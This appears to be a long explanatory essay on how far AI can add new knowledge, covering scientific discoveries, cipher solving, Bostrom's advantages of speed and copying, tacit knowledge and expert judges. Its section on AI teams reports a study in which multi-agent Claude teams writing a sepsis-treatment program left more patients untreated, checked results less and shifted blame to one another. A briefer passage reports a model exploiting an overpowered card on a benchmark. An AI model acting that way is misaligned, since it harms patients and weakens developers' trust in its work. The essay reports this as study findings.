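The cases most like Swanson's come from biology, and the clearest date from 2025. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose, debate and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain parasitic pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. His group had spent years on the problem and had confirmed an answer in the laboratory, but had not yet published it. The DNA travels in virus-like particles and takes tails from different viruses, which let the particles enter different bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first among its five hypotheses. Penadés later told *New Scientist* that the pieces had all been published, but in different places. The case is therefore a good example of joining known results, although Penadés's group had found the answer first.

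Ross King and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a question whose answer nobody knew. They asked it for pairs of cheap, approved drugs, not normally used against cancer, that might together kill breast cancer cells. Three of the first 12 pairs worked better in the laboratory than the combinations the researchers had chosen for comparison. One of the three combined simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, with disulfiram, which treats alcoholism. The team gave GPT-4 the results, and three of its next four suggestions also showed a positive effect. The first batch's success rate of one in four is far higher than one in a thousand. But many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, and Elicit notes that laboratory successes of this sort have so far been modest findings in simple systems that are quick to test.

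### Searching where answers are easy to check

Historical ciphers are a much easier case for a machine, because a wrong answer usually looks wrong. A clerk replaced letters, syllables or whole words with symbols or numbers from a secret list. The solver guesses part of the list, checks whether the message starts to make sense, and revises the guess. Wide reading helps because the solver needs to recognise old spellings, stock phrases and the names of people and places.

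In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of these ciphers, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026). The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September. Few specialists work on old ciphers, so some of these had probably remained unsolved as much from lack of attention as from difficulty.

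The mathematician Claude Shannon explained in the 1940s why a solver can trust a solution. If a cipher simply swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, there are 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. Ordinary English is so predictable that each letter of the message rules out about 3.2 bits' worth of keys. After roughly

88 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters,

only one key is likely to give readable text. A cipher with hundreds of code numbers needs a longer message, but the principle is the same. A false solution to a long enough message almost never passes, whereas in the medical example 500,000 false links did.

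### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematics has the same advantage, because a computer can check a proof or a counterexample. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, his friend Akhil Mathew had suggested the question, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had worked on it during the World Cup final.

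The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, but two distant points might still land on the same spot. The conjecture was that this cannot happen when the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, and that another polynomial map will then always reverse the first. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives Alpöge's counterexample, which turns (x, y, z) into

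f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle within about a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

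The map is easy to check, but it would have been extremely hard to find by trial and error. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Their Jacobian determinant can have up to 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant term must be zero. Terence Tao makes a similar count in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* and concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

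A day after the announcement, Andy Jiang, also using AI, found a geometric explanation, which *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) develops further. It starts from the familiar fact that a cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Multiplying the factors therefore sends three points to one. Mathematicians were surprised that, after one removes the right surfaces, the space of factors and the space of products both become ordinary three-dimensional space. In Boden's terms this looks like exploration, carried out very well. One could also call it joining known results, since the ingredients were old, but unlike in the fish oil case, no pair of published findings pointed to the answer.

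Mathematicians quickly built on it. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) used the geometric idea to construct further counterexamples in three, four and five dimensions, with help from Claude on the proofs. The two-dimensional case is still open.

The strongest evidence that AI can supply the ideas itself comes from computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables joining a group of towns. An algorithm has to look at every possible link, so the best possible running time is proportional to the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved this with an algorithm that makes random choices, and in 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song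 achieved it without randomness. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

The result also settles a question about an older algorithm. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that doesn't use randomness and proved that no other method that works by comparing costs could beat it by more than a constant factor, but they could not work out how fast it was. Since a method of this kind exists with a running time proportional to the number of links, theirs must have that property too. Their algorithm had been in print for 24 years before anyone could prove this.

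## What do speed and copying add to knowledge?

A person who knew everything a model knows could still answer only one question at a time. A model writes much faster than a person, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats speed and copying as advantages separate from knowledge, but today's systems have only some of what he described.

### Ten advantages and three forms

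The book passage that AI Impacts reproduces divides the ten advantages into hardware and software. They also fall into four groups by what they do.

| Group | Bostrom's advantages | Do today's systems have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster computing elements, faster internal signals, room for more elements | Yes, but the gain in finished work is far smaller than the gain in hardware |
| Memory | More storage, greater reliability and lifespan | Storage yes; the hardware doesn't tire, but models still make things up |
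| Copying | Exact duplicates, shared goals, shared memories | Duplicates yes; shared memories mostly during training; shared goals only in part |
| Editing | Easy experiments on the mind itself, new modules and algorithms | Yes, developers retrain models and add abilities such as image input |

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, so a brain can be at most about 60 centimetres wide if a signal has to cross it and return within a hundredth of a second. An electronic system under the same limit could be as large as a dwarf planet. But the ten-million ratio doesn't carry over to writing speed, because a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at the same time and a language model needs a vast number of calculations for every word.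 A leading model typically writes on the order of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, a second, while a good typist writes about one word a second. The model's advantage in writing speed is therefore closer to a hundredfold than to ten millionfold.

Bostrom also describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thinks any of these could eventually build the other two.

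Current models come closest to the speed form, at least on tasks they can already do. Companies are pursuing the collective form with large teams of agents, and they may soon have many agents available. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion if they all run on cheap models. But more speed or more copies will not necessarily produce the quality form, because a system that can't understand a proof may still fail to understand it when it runs faster or in more copies.

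### How copies pool what they learn

Copies can do something that people cannot, which is to merge what they have learned. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The procedure works like this:

1. The developer starts with N identical copies of a model.
2. Each copy reads different text. A program works out the small change to the parameters, Δwᵢ, that would improve copy i's predictions on its own text.
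3. The program averages these changes: Δw = (1/N) · Σ Δwᵢ.
4. Every copy adds Δw to its parameters. The copies are then identical again, and each has gained something from all N texts.
5. The process repeats with new text.

The averaging works because each parameter does the same job in every copy. The connections in two people's brains don't match in this way, so a surgeon can't pass on a skill by listing the strengths of her synapses. She has to explain and demonstrate, and the student has to build his own version, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated from 17 languages that speech carries about 39 bits a second, and Landauer's experiments suggest that people retain only about 2 bits a second. Reciting the 2 trillion bits of fact that a trillion-parameter model might hold would take about 1,600 years of nonstop speech.

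AI companies already train large models in roughly this way, on thousands of chips at once. In the simplest version, the averaged change is exactly the one a single copy would have made if it had read all N texts before updating. Pooling therefore teaches the copies nothing that one copy couldn't have learned alone, but it lets them finish in months instead of centuries. However, Hinton points out that digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy to run the same model identically on different machines, while a brain uses very little energy.

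### Learning after training

The pooling stops when the developer finishes training. If one copy then discovers that a pump manual gives the wrong pressure, the other copies won't know unless someone passes on a note or the developer trains a later model on the conversation. Most deployed models don't share what they learn in the way Bostrom imagined, with a billion copies synchronising every hour. A model that keeps learning can also lose what it knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but he has a stake in being right because he co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning.

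For now, models mostly learn on the job by writing notes. The research group Epoch AI tests how well this works in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. A model plays the opening segment ten times and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. It may keep notes throughout, and only the better of its last two games counts.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models played no better after 30 games than at the start, and all scored far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. Their main weakness was "fatigue", which makes the player lose cards. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more explicit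 guide later helped more.

That finding was out of date within months. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's author page *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because the test was meant to measure broader learning. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports substantial improvement over ten games for Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

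The comparison with people is rough. The human scores came from thirteen volunteers, and Epoch AI measured their progress from their first two games, which they knew wouldn't count. It measured the models' progress from a separate run in which the first two games did count. This difference may exaggerate how much people learned, so the models could be closer to people than the results suggest.

Two other tests also show models learning within a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve levels in unfamiliar game-like environments. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models 134 long tasks, from software engineering to theorem proving, with at least 12 hours for each. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far after t hours closely followed

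S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the climb is. ByteDance's researchers estimate that learning speed has doubled about every three months in models released since September 2025. On this curve, an agent that merely works faster reaches the same ceiling sooner. They also found that one long run did better than several fresh starts, so extra copies that each begin from nothing are a poor substitute for experience.

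In both the board game and *EdgeBench*, the model keeps what it learns only in its notes and working text, and it loses both unless someone saves them. But a file of notes is easy to copy. If models become good at writing notes, what one copy learns in an afternoon of practice could help every other copy by evening. That would be a modest version of the memory sharing Bostrom had in mind.

### When thinking is only part of the work

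Speed helps less when a project spends much of its time on something other than thinking. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about machines with many processors. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a ten-year project spends two years, or 20 percent of its time, waiting for experiments. Then p is 0.8. Thinking ten times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it 1/0.2 = 5 times faster, because the two years of waiting remain. If waiting took up eight of the ten years, infinitely fast thinking would save only two years.

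Extra copies face the same limit when one step depends on the result of the previous one. This could slow even AI research done by AI, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*.

Amdahl's formula treats waiting time as fixed, but a research team can often change it. Copies could supervise several experiments at once, if the laboratory has the equipment. A model with broad coverage of the literature might also help the team find that someone has already done one of the experiments, or that a quicker one would answer the same question. Halving the waiting in the first example would raise the maximum speed-up from five to ten. In fields where experiments are slow, choosing the right experiment may therefore help more than thinking quickly.

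### Are many copies a community?

Human groups owe much of their ability to differences between their members, and identical copies of an AI system start without those differences. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown in groups. In their account, past leaps came from language, writing and institutions, which joined minds into larger units, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe could help run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. They therefore expect the next leap to come from large mixed societies of people and AI agents, and think the idea of a single godlike machine is almost certainly wrong.

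The same essay contains the best counterargument in favor of copies. Evans and colleagues describe their earlier finding that some models trained to reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, produce debates between different points of view as they reason. When the researchers encouraged this pattern, the models did better on hard problems. If one model can usefully argue with itself, two copies with different instructions can presumably do the same with each other. The essay also describes agents that copy themselves, give each copy a different subtask and then combine the results.

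The network scientist Petter Holme is less hopeful. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he replies that groups also produce collective stupidity, and that each additional effort in science already yields less. He would rather stop arguing from analogies with human society, including the ones he makes himself. The question is partly one of measurement, because a group corrects its members' mistakes only if the members make different ones.

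If 15 advisers each answer 80 percent of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 99.6 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 80 percent of the time, no better than a single adviser.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 different models and found that their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the vote often missed it. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

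Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base design. Part of the overlap comes from the tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer. But some of the questions were flawed, so a shared "error" could be a correct answer. People who learned from the same textbooks also share mistakes, and these studies don't show whether models do so more.

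Copies of one model probably give more similar answers than different models do, but asking the same model repeatedly can still help. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had a model solve school mathematics problems many times each. Taking its most common answer raised its score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Each attempt involves some randomness, so a slip in arithmetic may happen in one attempt but not the next. However, an error learned from the training text is likely to appear in most of them.

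Copies may also fail to work well together even when they share a goal. Bostrom expected a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common purpose, to avoid the coordination problems of human organisations. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. It compared one agent working alone with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a project manager divided the job among eight programmers.

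One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and more than a quarter of the test patients had sepsis. The agents had to choose, and teams usually left more sepsis patients untreated to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

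The researchers used another model to look for an explanation in the transcripts. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they noticed, they were more likely to treat it as somebody else's problem. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. A model's capability doesn't reliably predict its gap. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference.

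The result concerns what the teams chose to sacrifice and doesn't show that they wrote worse software. An earlier study by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues, which supplied the two jobs, concluded that AI organisations are more effective than single agents but less aligned with what their developers want. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that different roles can help if someone is responsible for the whole. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code.

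## What do experts know that was never written down?

The written record leaves out much of what experts use at work. Some of this knowledge is tacit, so a surgeon may be unable to explain how hard to pull on a thread. Some is local and short-lived. A warehouse manager knows which of today's deliveries is running late, but nobody will record it, and by tomorrow it won't matter. Other knowledge is kept private, as when a drug company records every failed compound but keeps the records secret. A remedy for one of these gaps may not help with the others.

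### Knowing without being able to tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, originated the idea that people know more than they can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist, who knows how to keep her balance but usually can't say how she does it, and may even be completely wrong about it. Polanyi argues that she attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small movements to carry it out. She knows those movements only through what they achieve together. If she turned all her attention to them, the skill would break down, just as a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

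Polanyi thought recognition works in the same way. British police used to build a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was only one clue. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs, then recognised him in a film that showed him walking. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but Polanyi considered that knowledge useless until they learned to apply it at the bedside.

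This argument shows that instructions are not enough, but it leaves open whether examples are. Polanyi's own medical students learn from examples, and so do language models. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human conversation and made little progress, as Noahpinion points out. Models then learned to converse from text in which nobody had stated those principles. Text must therefore carry some of its writers' tacit knowledge, at least about using language. It carries much less about using a scalpel, because an operation report contains hardly any trace of the surgeon's hand movements.

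Some tacit knowledge eventually gets written down. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of the TEA laser, an early high-voltage gas laser. It worked only if the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode was short, which the circuit diagram didn't show. Scientists who worked from the diagram put the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and their lasers failed. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. People generally understood only later that a long wire has too much inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current.

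Once someone publishes an explanation of why an expert's habit works, a model can read it. But researchers keep developing habits that work before anyone can explain why, so they always have a head start. The value of that head start depends on how long the explanation takes to be published.

### The man on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek was interested in knowledge that people could easily put into words but that would be of little use by the time it reached anyone else. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against governments planning a whole economy from the centre. He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought this was only a small part of what an economy needs. The rest is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about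 to sail half empty.

Hayek argued that statistics cannot convey such facts to a central planner. To produce a total, a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. He concluded that the decision should be left to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

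AI weakens part of this argument. A company can connect a model directly to its stock records and delivery trackers, without averaging the data first. Copies of the model can also work on the spot in thousands of companies at once. But someone still has to notice what the records don't cover, such as a colleague's unused talent. Hayek also thought people's local knowledge is useful only if they make the decision themselves or actively cooperate with whoever does, and a worker who expects the system to replace him may not cooperate.

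### Lee's case for knowledge over computing power

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has a master's degree in computer science, applied Hayek's argument to AI in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023). Lee believes that chess has misled people about AI. Both players can see the whole board and the rules never change, so a chess program can always get better with more computing power. But knowledge matters at least as much as computing power when inventing a technology or running an organisation. Knowledge also doesn't transfer between tasks the way computing power does, since knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket.

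According to Lee, much of the knowledge that matters to the economy is in people's heads and private databases, not in any public data set. He therefore expected rocket companies to build, or help build, the best AI for designing rockets, and concluded that many competing organisations would share the lead.

Lee also suspected that AI systems would start to level off around the human level on many tasks once they had reached the frontier of human knowledge, a forecast we can now check. He compared them to a physics student who reaches the frontier of her field after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat what she already knew. To get beyond the frontier, AI systems would need trial and error in the real world, which is slow and usually requires other people's help. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials to find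 a good light-bulb filament.

In mathematics, AI did not level off. In 2026 it produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a new spanning-tree algorithm, neither of which was in any textbook. The comparison with the student leaves out that AI can keep practising on problems a computer can mark after the textbooks run out. But Lee's reasoning explains this exception quite well, because mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules and no hidden information. These results are therefore weak evidence about fields where an idea has to be tried out on customers or patients.

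Biology is a harder test. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how the company and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard method for copying DNA. Over several rounds of experiments, the model introduced a new mechanism that went beyond the published method. But this took trial and error, as Lee said it would, and the companies had deliberately kept the system simple.

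Nick Bostrom gave Lee a different answer in an interview, suggesting that a smarter designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, like Lego bricks that click into place without anyone measuring them. Such designs would need fewer trials, though how many fewer would depend on the field.

None of this bears on Lee's claim about private knowledge, since a mathematician doesn't need a company's files. Privacy is technically the easiest gap to close, because the owner only has to let a model read the files and doesn't have to build its own. That helps the owner's system and staff, but it doesn't give AI systems in general an advantage over the experts who work for the owner.

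### Talking like an expert and doing the work

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, draw a distinction that helps describe what a model would have if it had access to everything that experts in a field write and say. "Contributory expertise" is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. "Interactional expertise", as Physics World's *Spot the physicist* explains, is fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise it. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often rely on interactional expertise.

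Collins had in mind his own experience with the physicists who search for gravitational waves. He began studying them in 1972 and later spent years at their conferences and dinners. He could discuss their work, but he couldn't do the calculations or help build a detector. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how he tested himself. A physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine other physicists then read the answers without names. Seven couldn't tell which answers were Collins's, and two thought he was the physicist.

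In 2015, after he had been less involved for several years, he took a harder version with eight questions. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 |
| Collins | 25 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 |
| Social scientists familiar with his work | 17 |

The astronomers had attended seminars and read papers on the subject, but they did only slightly better than the social scientists. Collins concludes that this kind of understanding comes from constant conversation with specialists and fades when the conversation stops. He had missed a change in the physicists' thinking himself, so on one question he gave a reason for building detectors underground that was a decade out of date. An AI system with access to the literature might have had an advantage over him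 on that question, because the newer view was in print by 2011.

The idea of interactional expertise came out of a debate about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a computer would need a body to become intelligent in a human way. The AI researcher Doug Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was severely disabled from birth but had become entirely fluent through conversation. Collins took a middle position, arguing that nobody could talk about tennis if no group of people had ever played it, but that an individual can learn what it is to play by talking with those who do. If he is right, a language model's lack of a body doesn't prevent it from understanding a practical field.

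But Collins doubts that the published record is a good substitute for conversation with experts. He learned from physicists, among other things, whom to ignore. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose claims others no longer believed, published a paper reporting new evidence that he had detected gravitational waves. Collins asked around and found that he was the only one who had read it. To an outsider, the paper looked as if it might win a Nobel Prize, and nearly 20 years later it still passed the automatic screening of a major physics archive.

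Collins and Thorne apply this to language models, which have no access to the closed groups where experts talk. They say models are increasingly better than people "at librarianship" and can search the literature as well as a doctoral student, but do not match one in original thought. They accept that computers may contribute to research in what they call "hypernormal" fields, where everyone agrees on the methods and the work is solving set puzzles. In other fields, they say, models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question.

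Collins and Thorne's evidence is a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one holding a car and the others goats. The host then opens another box to show a goat, and switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025 all 20 models they asked recommended switching. None of the models considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, but all ten people whose answers the researchers kept did.

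This is a neat but small demonstration of how a familiar answer can crowd out a detail. The researchers discarded four other human answers, and it isn't wrong to assume that a contestant wants the car. Later models have also done well on problems whose answers nobody had written down, including unfamiliar games and open questions in mathematics and computer science. Collins and Thorne could say that such fields are hypernormal, but if they call every field in which AI succeeds hypernormal, no result could count against their claim.

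The two researchers make a stronger point about spoken conversation. Laboratories could record their meetings and give a model the transcripts, but the researchers think giving models speech from everywhere would be dangerous. Expert groups control who takes part in their discussions, and a model that learned from all recorded talk would have no such filter.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether written advice can replace hands-on laboratory training. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet either with AI tools blocked or with access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. They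 received safety training, but no one taught them the techniques.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In that group, 69 percent grew human cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, although that difference could be due to chance. The people in the AI group who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

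The models of the time did extremely well on written questions. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). But the novices could not turn that knowledge into finished work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, probably because a video shows what a person's hands are doing. Novices may also not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, so we can't infer from the trial how much a model would help a trained biologist.

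Tacit knowledge explains only part of the result. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, because it depends on sterile technique and on telling by sight whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, and it was the task on which AI seemed to help most. Few people completed a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. On that task, the models often made mistakes in written knowledge, giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials.

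Newer models may make fewer of those mistakes, but the trial can't show how much difference that would make. Its participants mostly used models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models often gave advice without seeing the experiment.

The trial was also too small for such a difficult task. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for those models and users, but a moderate one is quite possible.

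### Recording what workers do

Noah Smith accepts that much industrial knowledge is tacit but thinks AI could capture it. On Noahpinion, he cites Zeiss's mirrors for chipmaking machines, which are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. He argues that if the method for making them could fit in a blueprint, Chinese hackers would have stolen it, and that if a few former employees could explain it, Chinese companies would have paid them millions to do so. China has a similar advantage in rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Its refiners have spent four decades collecting small chemical tricks that American and Japanese companies can't copy quickly.

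Smith proposes that American refiners give their workers smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do, and put sensors throughout their plants. An AI system would look for patterns in the recordings and suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the refiners would keep those that worked and repeat the process. Smith offers no results to show that this works.

Polanyi wrote that studies of a worker's movements can identify some elements of a skill and help with training, but are always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover the knack of combining those elements. This is a good objection to writing a manual from recordings of the movements, but it applies less well to a machine that learns from the recordings and then practises.

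Surgery provides some evidence that a machine can learn a skill without anyone putting it into words. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot on recordings of people performing one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts a duct and an artery. The robot then completed that stage on all eight pig gallbladders in the test without human intervention. The test was small, and the organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

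A refinery can measure the purity of each batch, so an AI system only has to find out which changes improve purity, without perfectly copying the workers' skill. The measurements reduce the need for workers to explain what they know, but the plant still has to run experiments to test the changes.

Smith hopes that such systems will help weaker companies catch up with the leaders, and they might if the weaker companies can find the tricks for themselves. The leaders have little reason to share their recordings, so knowledge that used to be tacit would become private. It would also become easier to steal. According to Smith, Zeiss's secrets are safe because no file contains them, but a complete recording of its workshop would contain them.

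### Turning experts' judgment into data

During the boom in "expert systems" in the 1980s and 1990s, programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules for a computer. Collins (2024) says in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that these systems failed when a situation called for tacit knowledge, such as knowing when it is legitimate to break a rule. Current efforts also use interviews, but combine them with a model that can apply a written standard to cases its writers did not foresee.

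OpenAI did this for medicine in 2025 with HealthBench, a test for which 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for marking answers to health questions. A company called Forum AI has done it for news. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method. Its researchers showed experts AI-written answers and asked what they noticed, what they compared the answers with and what would have changed their minds. The researchers turned the interviews into written standards, had other experts apply these to examples, and then adjusted an automated judge until it agreed with the experts as closely as possible.

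One standard is the quality of the sources an answer cites, which is close to what Collins learned from his physicists. The company compared its expert-guided judge, built with Anthropic's Claude, with two judges that AI agents had designed without expert guidance. The guided judge scored 0.79 at spotting sources that experts considered bad, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The unguided judge that used Claude scored 0.03, and the one that used OpenAI's Codex scored 0.30.

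The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the company's method. Its experts counted commercial, informal and state-controlled sources as bad, along with sources that covered topics outside their expertise, but the unguided agents weren't given these criteria. A one-page definition might have closed part of the gap. Even the guided judge was much worse at ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, where its correlation with the experts was 0.37. The result still shows that experts can put part of this judgment into words well enough for a machine to apply it to new cases.

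Forum AI built its judge to evaluate models. Developers can also use such judges in training to mark a model's practice answers, which would give the model feedback that ordinary text lacks. Goldfarb and colleagues did not test whether this improves the model's own judgment. Training this way would also pass on the experts' mistakes, because the judge is trained to match their judgments whether or not they are right.

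The method depends on experts agreeing. Forum AI's experts agreed well about types of source but less well about whether an answer leaned to the political left or right. On political lean, their agreement fell just below the company's minimum. When a larger group of experts still can't agree on a case, the company takes a majority vote. The judge is then trained to treat the majority's answer as correct, and the data leaves out the others' reasons for disagreeing.

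## Where does more knowledge stop helping?

When experts disagree, one of them may know more than the others. In other cases, nobody can know the answer because it depends on chance or on details too fine to measure. A system that had learned everything experts know, written or unwritten, would still get some of these cases wrong.

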